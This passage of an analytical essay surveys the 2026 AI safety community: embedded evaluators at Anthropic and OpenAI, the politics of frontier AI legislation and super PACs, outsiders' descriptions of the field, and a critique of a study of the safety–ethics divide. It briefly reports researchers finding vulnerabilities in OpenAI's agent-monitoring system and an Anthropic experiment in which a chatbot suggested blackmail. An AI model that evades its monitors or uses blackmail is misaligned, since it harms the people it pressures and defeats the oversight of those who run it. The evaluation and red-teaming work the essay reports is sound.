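Apollo Research also accepted a limit on publishing what OpenAI employees tell its team. It can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. That right is important because without it, readers could mistake a gap in the evidence for a finding of no problems.

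### What redaction costs

The most informative test of these arrangements so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that METR's staff saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers, but did not try the unreleased models. Most of them thought Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or three times the old pace.

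The access let METR correct one of Anthropic's public claims. In an August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is a serious one for anyone who wants the race to slow down, because a full account of how Anthropic sped up its research would help its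 rivals do the same.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing". Financial auditors check accounts against settled standards, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence made public so that people can work out what the standards should be. Her argument conflicts directly with McCandlish's, because the training details that would help outsiders judge the danger may also help competitors.

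### Are the evaluators independent?

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to be trusted with this work. In September, before Anthropic announced METR's terms, Gyges (2026) concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a Berkeley office that also hosts some company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

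METR has dealt with financial conflicts of interest better than social ones, such as a researcher going easy on a friend, which neither its funding nor rules about money can prevent. It is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so it doesn't need the companies' money. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate.

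METR's record suggests that friendship has not kept it quiet. It corrected Anthropic's figure, and one of its employees spent three weeks with a colleague from Redwood Research attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. These findings were embarrassing for the companies but probably not very expensive. A harder test would be a finding that ought to stop a company from selling a profitable model.

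Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, which is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR can now publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes, which is a real gain, but a critical report doesn't stop a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. A regulator with the power to block a model could give their findings that weight, and three proposals in Congress would create one.

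## Do the groups act together in politics?

American safety groups have been trying to get binding laws on frontier AI since 2024. They won their biggest fight alongside people who care little about superintelligence, and some of their worst quarrels have been with safety-minded people at AI companies.

### The split over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules. The bill's three sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode AI), and Economic Security Project Action, which mostly campaigns on incomes and monopolies.

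Anthropic offered in July to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company preferred making developers liable for actual catastrophes to having the state enforce safety rules before any harm had happened. Wiener accepted several of its changes. In August Amodei told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI, which also employed many safety researchers, opposed the bill and said that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies then signed a letter supporting the bill, and some of them openly disagreed with their employers. Newsom vetoed it in September.

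Anthropic and the sponsors agreed that catastrophe was possible but disagreed about when the state should step in. Liability is a poor remedy for extinction because nobody would be left to sue, though it might still discourage smaller disasters.

### Defending the states

In 2025 the safety groups had an easier task, because they only had to block a proposal. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, and his allies wanted Congress to penalise states that regulated AI. Encode and other safety groups opposed the proposal, as did child-safety campaigners. According to Justen, the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul also opposed it, as did Bernie Sanders on the left.

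These allies had different reasons. Safety groups wanted states to be free to pass laws like SB 1047, while populist Republicans distrusted the technology companies and worried about jobs, children and religious values. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the amendment to remove the plan, was especially concerned about children and musicians. The 99-1 vote is therefore weak evidence of the safety groups' own strength, since fear of superintelligence does not explain so large a majority.

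The coalition held together in November, when Sacks's side tried to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill and more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against it. In December Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" rules. States kept passing AI laws anyway, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

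The groups faced a harder test in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a trade. Their draft bill would have overridden state AI laws for three years and, in return, required large developers to publish plans for managing the risks of their models, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, repeats its author's earlier verdict that the draft was "the best AI bill that Congress hasn't introduced yet". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the trade. He told ArcaMax that states had already done far more than the draft would on child safety and consumer protection. A group that cared only about catastrophe could have accepted the trade, so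 his opposition is some evidence that the safety groups were also protecting their allies' interests.

The draft also had opponents in industry and the labour movement, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

In September, 20 organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate with their minimum demands for a federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine advanced models, and states to remain free to go further. They included safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family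 Studies. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed as an individual.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic then tried to interest Congress in its own bill, which leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz described it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it would override so much state law that passing it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing.

Nathan Calvin of Encode mainly objected that some of the draft's language seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous models, while the federal government would have had to meet an "enormously high bar" to block one itself. He accepted that the draft also contained good provisions.

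A company that has to obey many states' laws has an ordinary business reason to prefer one set of national rules, which could also cover developers in states that pass no laws of their own. But Encode had just signed a letter that made keeping state laws a minimum condition, so the company and the safety groups were lobbying Congress for incompatible policies.

### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals on frontier AI that Congress had by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

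| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
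| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The September letter suggests which bills its signatories could support. The SAFE AI Act meets all of their main conditions. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office. The revised FRONTIER Act fails the most important condition because it has no binding standards.

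Fathom, by contrast, wants competing private verifiers to check AI systems. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told Capitol Releases in July that writing perfect rules and freezing them in place wouldn't work, and he praised the original FRONTIER Act for relying on verifiers instead. Another group, the Alliance for a Better Future, called that version one of the strongest attempts yet at a federal framework. The disagreement is serious because government standards can go out of date within months, but private verifiers who compete for customers may become lenient.

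The SAFE AI Act would also let the government's AI standards centre require limits on the growth of capabilities, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. Amodei proposed such speed limits in November, and the protesters outside his company want a ban. Both could support the clause, though the protesters would have to trust officials to use it. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

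### Rival campaign money

Safety groups and AI companies also fight over who sits in Congress, mainly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The larger network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) describes it as pushing for rapid AI development and lighter regulation. Its rival, Public First, followed a few months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit linked to it, on condition that none of the money went on elections. Brockman and Amodei, who both called for limits on AI in the autumn, were therefore funding opposite sides of the campaign.

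Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. But its three super PACs had reported only $75.8 million by July, according to the tracker Citation Needed. Some of the difference may be in its affiliated non-profit, which doesn't have to name its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a total of more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors by late September. That total includes money from more than one side, since both Anthropic and OpenAI are among the donors.

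The Public First and Leading the Future networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI, was running for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First backed him, Leading the Future opposed him, and he lost. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reported in July that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and one had lost, and that Public First's candidates had lost only Bores's race out of 11. These records may partly reflect which candidates the networks chose, since super PACs that want to be seen winning often back candidates who would have won anyway.

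The industry's results were worse in the general election. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Democrats won back Congress, so it is hard to tell how much AI had to do with these losses. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

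The best-known figures from election night don't separate out AI money either. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million in combined AI and cryptocurrency industry spending on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

Not everybody who wanted stricter rules worked through Public First, which has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans and launched a $15 million project to help Republican candidates. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded with support from tech workers. It campaigns for safety rules and workers' rights and against AI billionaires' spending on elections, which makes it an awkward partner for Public First's network, which received a million dollars from Amodei. Guardrails Alliance had nearly $400,000 in the summer,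 when Leading the Future had about $31 million. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October another group, Guardrails Action, threatened candidates who wouldn't commit to safety regulation with "active, mobilized opposition".

### Private advice, paid videos and protest

For most of its history the field tried to influence politics through private advice. Its donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research groups and grants to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The money also paid to train people who went on to work in government. Members avoided publicity partly because they feared it would start a race to superintelligence, according to Transformer. They had some reason for this fear, since Bostrom's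 bestseller on the subject helped to inspire OpenAI. But few outsiders knew what the advisers wanted or who paid them, which made both the left and the technology industry suspicious.

ControlAI advertises to the public, emails politicians directly, and now also pays people who make online videos. Its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that it sponsored received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind and plans to spend $100,000 a month, a rate at which it would take almost 18 years to match what the super PACs spent on Bores.

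View counts are a poor measure of persuasion. Green himself leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". Drew Spartz, who makes AI safety videos, made one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail, and it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. A movement that depends on experts' credibility should probably be nervous about titles like that.

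Street protests have been small. The march on Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. One of its demands was that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else did. At the November protest against the company, protesters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. The outline of the SAFE AI Act happened to come out the same day, and it shows how close the protesters' demand had come to what some members of Congress were willing to put in writing.

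Advising and protest can help each other, because an adviser who wants modest rules sounds more reasonable when protesters are demanding a ban. They also interfere with each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over its approach to safety, sees a real risk that many safety advocates are "too cozy" with the AI companies to propose anything that would hurt them much. Someone whose influence depends on those relationships could fairly reply that protests outside a company's office can strain them.

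### Does the movement need the public?

Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the campaign group Humans First, thinks arguments about AI safety will never match the industry's money. He thinks the field needs allies with power of their own, and that people will turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres long before extinction. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains AI risk to ordinary people, worries mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners have to "take side roads" to reach that subject. Akshyae Singh, a co-founder of the Frame Fellowship for online creators, says a small and homogeneous field can't expect to speak for people it has left out.

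Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, disagrees. He thinks the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could waste both. The movement might also become an "omnicause" that takes on everyone's complaints about AI and neglects the risk of extinction. Campaigns against new data centres, for example, can draw crowds but may do little to make a superintelligence safe.

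Opinion research by the Seismic Foundation, which works on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI. McCoy can use this to argue that the field needs other people's issues to get public attention, and Leicht can use it to argue that those people will drop the issue of extinction as soon as they have to bargain.

So far the allies haven't dropped catastrophic risk. The consumer and family groups that signed the September letter endorsed the statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", and the SAFE AI Act directly addresses recursive self-improvement. This is better than Leicht would predict, but he would expect the allies to drop the issue during a real negotiation, and neither the letter nor the bill has gone through one. McCoy's best evidence is the 2025 fight over state laws, but the allies never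 had to agree then on what a good law would contain.

MIRI now agrees with part of McCoy's view. Soares and Yudkowsky met Sanders at MIRI's offices in February, and Soares spoke at the March protest.

A larger public also makes it harder to control what people do in the movement's name. On 10 April somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Other people in AI also quickly condemned the attack, while many strangers online cheered it.

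Campaigners have also disciplined their own side for violent language. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want the labs closed. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, and points out that if warnings of disaster reliably radicalised people, one might expect decades of climate campaigning to have produced more violence. That is reassuring about movements in general, but an occasional individual could still turn violent.

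### A small alliance inside a larger crowd

Nobody directs the AI safety community in politics. Encode attacked a bill that Anthropic wrote, and Amodei is paying for a pro-regulation campaign while other safety advocates protest outside his company.

Some American policy groups, however, have a fairly stable alliance that does much of what a faction does. All three sponsors of SB 1047 signed the letter to the Senate two years later. Brad Carson, who runs Public First's Democratic arm, also co-founded ARI, so the alliance has a link to campaign money. Its members also compromise. Bourgon signed a letter that didn't ask for a halt, although MIRI wants one.

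Most of the community isn't in this alliance. Staff at the government institutes can't openly lobby for a bill, many academics have never tried, and people inside the companies have signed letters both for and against their employers' positions. The populists and child-safety campaigners are allies on particular issues. Bannon and Sanders both want states to be able to regulate AI, and a federal bill will have to offer each of them something else to keep them together.

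## How do outside observers describe the community, and where do they go wrong?

Outsiders suddenly took an interest in the AI safety community in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within days, commentators were calling the community a front for those companies, a left-wing influence campaign and a doomsday cult. It is unlikely to be all three, but the common descriptions usually start from something true.

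### A corporate plot

David Sacks, who ran AI policy at the White House until March and now chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made the most prominent accusation. Amodei had just proposed that companies slow down together, with governments helping where the law was an obstacle. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks replied that they were free to slow down but should stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also told them to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause. He called the mood "a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) and suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as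 political ploy for major players*).

Fortune (2023) had already reported this accusation, quoting the investor Marc Andreessen's warning that regulation could create "a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. People who want more regulation also worry about this. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

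AI companies benefit from talk of extinction. In *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas list several ways. Such talk makes the technology sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It can lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. It also draws attention away from copyright, surveillance and low pay.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) gives three reasons for rejecting the corporate plot story: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

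Alexander's first reason is strong. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or higher. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. If fear were mainly a sales technique, we would expect him to use it. Some of Alexander's other examples are weaker, because Hinton worked at Google until 2023, and Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon used to work at AI companies. Still, when Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and people don't usually risk their own money to help with someone else's marketing.

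For the second reason, Alexander points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate about AI strategy between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others, when Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to get companies to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Amodei's 2026 plan for pacing is recognisably the same idea, so he can't have invented it to protect Anthropic's market share.

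The same story is less flattering to Greg Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's own proposal for limits in November 2026. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how the coalition would help OpenAI raise money and win. Brockman may have changed his mind since. But anyone arguing from leaders' early views has to make the case separately for each leader, and the case is much stronger for Amodei.

The third reason is harder to assess. A company that asks governments for favours by telling them its product might kill everyone risks having the product banned. But Anthropic's warnings didn't stop it from selling shares to the public in November, so they can't have hurt its business very much.

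Alexander's arguments show that the worry is mostly sincere, but a sincere person can still write a law that suits their employer. The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill showed that capture is a real danger, and some of the people watching for it belong to the community that Sacks accuses. How much a law favours established companies depends on its details. SB 1047 covered only very expensive models, so it would have spared nearly all start-ups. A requirement for approval before release could favour established companies more, because a newcomer would have to satisfy the regulator before earning anything.

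Sacks told the companies that if they wanted to avoid superintelligence, they could simply "agree not to build it". But antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they make, which is why Amodei wanted the government's help. Each company could legally stop on its own, but it would have to trust the others to do the same.

### The September backlash

Sacks was one of many critics. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published on the website Model Republic, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and identify dozens of accounts that were attacking people who warn about AI. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the evaluator METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had been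 around for a long time, and their use jumped immediately after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

Johnston found that much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. They included the accounts of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants lighter regulation. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account saying that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

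Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, so he is a party to the dispute he describes. But he concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to bring their message about AI risk to the public, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

Johnston's method can show which of the accounts he chose were loud, and that they became louder at the same time. It can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry, because he looked for accounts that were promoting the attack. The timing is also weak evidence of coordination, since everyone had just read the same viral posts. Johnston found heavy posting from commentators with no known industry ties, and from a few people on the left who dismiss the fears as company hype. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considers anxiety about AI rational but calls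 the conversation after Coxon's resignation "absurd and irresponsible", a view someone could easily reach without being paid.

Johnston says the accusation of a bought campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". This is a fair reply to a charge of hypocrisy. But it also means that neither side can win the argument by pointing to the other's funding, because people may sincerely hold views that match their financial interests, including an investor in AI who believes regulation would be a disaster and a safety researcher on a grant who fears extinction.

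The attacks are also somewhat inconsistent with each other. A left-wing movement against big technology companies would want quite different laws from people scheming to entrench Anthropic and OpenAI. People who already disliked regulation may not have needed to choose between the two accusations.

### A donor network that steers government

The best-known version of this description is a 2023 *Politico* report that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Bristow and colleagues record a similar complaint from AI ethics researchers, who think the safety side is better organised, recruits college students more effectively and is better at placing sympathetic people in influential positions. These researchers also accuse it of failing to deal properly with conflicts of interest among political advisers.

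Outside observers are right that the community has donors and a network. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a "pipeline of talent" that donors' grants created and that leads to jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Someone who joined a Senate office in 2023 and met three AI advisers who had all read the same books and knew the same people in Berkeley would reasonably have suspected a coordinated plan.

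However, the network's access to government doesn't show that it steers government, and policy hasn't gone the way the network wanted. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, Congress has passed none of the frontier AI bills before it, and Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. Justen says that neither AI safety people nor AI ethicists hold positions of power in Trump's White House, and that both are frequent targets there. The description of a network steering policy fitted Washington better in 2023, when governments were setting up AI safety institutes and few other people had detailed proposals.

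The community's biggest victory, the defeat of the plan to penalise states, also depended on people no single donor could have brought together. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". He exaggerates, since they don't all want the same law, but Dustin Moskovitz's funding of a fellowship doesn't explain why Bannon opposes technology companies.

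Observers still have good reason to ask who funds advisers. An adviser may be sincere and yet owe the job to a donor who would not have funded someone with different views. Members of Congress can take this into account only if they know about it. The same goes for advisers and experts whom the AI companies support.

### A single ideology

Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI at Google until the company fired her in 2020, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians look forward to machine superintelligence, cosmists look forward to humanity's spread through space, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the far future. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres treated the seven as one bundle of ideas behind the attempt to build artificial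 general intelligence, and traced the bundle to eugenics.

Others have adopted the label. A writer in Prospect uses it as a criticism, "in the same spirit" as Gebru and Torres, and thinks the debate about AI otherwise seems "esoteric, if not entirely insane".

The label has some historical basis. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both on the Extropians' mailing list, where the argument about AI and extinction took shape, and effective altruists later funded much of the field. Traces of those ideas remain: one guest at the 2026 summit said that a future without present-day humans didn't have to count as disempowerment. Most voters would probably be surprised to hear this from someone who works on preventing extinction.

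Accelerationists have some of the same intellectual ancestors. The movement's founder, Guillaume Verdon, calls himself a post-humanist and says, in a passage Justen quotes, that intelligence will have to move to "non-biological substrates" to spread to the stars. Many Extropians hoped for something similar in the 1990s.

But the shared ancestry makes it hard to use the label to explain what people do. Prospect applies it to both the doomers and the accelerationists, who want opposite things from governments. Yudkowsky held something like Verdon's view in 1998 and reversed his policy within about four years, while still thinking that a superintelligence would transform the world. Because the ideology is compatible with both building AI as fast as possible and banning it, an outsider can't use it to predict which one a person will support.

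The label also fits fewer members each year. Hinton and Bengio came to AI safety through their own research on neural networks, and most recent safety papers have no visible tie to the field's known organisations or funders. According to Bristow and colleagues, Gebru and Torres themselves acknowledge that it is unclear how far AI developers and researchers endorse the bundle.

Safety researchers have called the criticism unfair, and some outsiders agree that it conflates distinct ideas. They argue that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. This seems right, because a person can want to survive without having a view on space colonization. The origins of the ideas matter more for questions of value, such as how much present harm people should accept for the sake of future generations. An outsider who disagrees with longtermism has good reason to ask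 how much a particular policy depends on it.

### One end of a line

Commentators often place opinion about AI on a line, with accelerationists at one end and doomers at the other. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, describes two narratives about AI governance. In the first, AI is so dangerous that the world must slow down and act together to keep control of it. In the second, America is in a race with China and must go as fast as possible, so safety rules get in the way. The group says these narratives lead to directly conflicting policies.

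It also points out that many of the big players "want to believe both at the same time", which a line can't show. Amodei, for example, wants companies to slow down and America to keep its lead over China. Justen found that nearly everyone in Washington says they want to beat China, and uses this to justify contradictory policies. Safety advocates argue that regulation will make people trust AI and adopt it faster, while the technology right and OpenAI argue that the government should leave companies alone. Safety advocates want to deny China advanced chips, but the technology right wants to sell chips liberally so that the world comes to depend on American technology.

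Journalists have also been describing more complicated divisions for years. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) appeared within days of the pause letter and described several groups with sometimes competing concerns. That June, Fortune identified "at least three extremes": the effort to prevent doomsday, Andreessen's laissez-faire position, and the firmly negative view of Meredith Whittaker, a leading critic of the industry. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described people who fear far-future risks, people alarmed by the practical problems of current chatbots and deepfakes, and people motivated by business or national security.

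In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions published by National Public Radio in September 2026, McQue (2026) writes that the battle over AI "is not a clash between two opposing sides" and describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. The illustration shows Gebru, Amodei, Sacks, Bannon, Hinton and the researcher Fei-Fei Li, who would be hard to place on a single spectrum. Gebru and Bannon both distrust the AI companies but have almost nothing else in common, and Amodei shares Hinton's fear of extinction while running one of the companies Hinton warns about.

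Some of the angriest opponents of AI aren't especially worried about superintelligence. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun described "AI populists", who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. They mostly protest and vote against data centres, though Sun also mentioned gunfire at the home of a politician who had supported one. She expects the anger to continue until people feel that they will share in AI's gains, and no standard for aligning superintelligence would give them that.

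Safety advocates also tend to like technology, according to Justen, who says the typical one "loves a good Waymo ride" in a driverless taxi. He finds more hatred of AI products among the left-leaning critics he calls "Bluesky AI", after the social network, than among people who think AI may end the world. This makes sense because people who expect AI to become superhuman are usually impressed by the current models, and critics who think chatbots are plagiarism machines have no reason to be.

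Placing people on a line from wanting faster AI to wanting slower AI is useful for some purposes, since legislators eventually vote yes or no on a bill and super PACs spend either for or against a candidate. It is a reasonable way to predict votes on the SAFE AI Act, but it wouldn't show whether two supporters of the bill would still agree about the next one.

### A quarrel with AI ethics

The last description divides people who criticise AI into two camps that compete for money and attention. The AI safety camp worries about extinction, and the AI ethics camp worries about present harms such as bias and surveillance. Many people in both camps also describe it this way. After the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in 2023, some ethics researchers complained that it focused too much on speculative dangers and ignored harm that AI companies were already causing.

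Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure the divide in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of the matching papers and discard those that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching terms came from one list. Only 9.5% of the papers matched terms from both lists and counted as mixed.

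The paper's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations took place within a camp. It also reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the camps. It concludes that the divide is "not merely rhetorical but structural", and that a few people connect the two camps.

The camps look much less separate in the network analysis, which covers the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in the collection. Of these, 27% had written only on safety and 22% only on ethics. The other 51% had used the vocabulary of both camps.

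The 83.1% is also hard to interpret, because authors get their labels from the papers they write. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author write a paper together, at least one of them becomes mixed, because the paper counts as safety, ethics or both, depending on which terms it matches. A pure safety author can therefore never have a pure ethics co-author. The calculation must have put mixed authors in one camp or the other, since otherwise it would have shown no collaboration between the camps.

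The other published percentages support the same conclusion. Among collaborations involving safety researchers, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and among those involving ethics researchers, 68.2% were with other ethics researchers. For every 100 collaborations between the two groups, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Collaborations within a group would make up 491 of the 591 total, or 83.1%, which leaves no room for a separate mixed group.

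If these researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about half of their collaborations would have been with people in their own camp. The actual share is far higher, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the divide. But part of the difference comes from the method, because sharing a paper makes co-authors' labels more alike even if nobody avoids working across camps.

The finding that a few bridges connect safety and ethics research is weaker. The abstract refers to papers, but the detailed results are about authors. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration would therefore exist without any divide between safety and ethics, because in most networks a few well-connected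 people link everybody else.

They also counted how many pairs of authors could be connected in a given number of steps, where each step goes from one person to a co-author.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one ethics author and one safety author were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance. This supports the view that something keeps the camps apart. But ethics authors were connected to each other even less often at that distance (15.0% of pairs), so some of the separation may be because ethics is a more scattered field.

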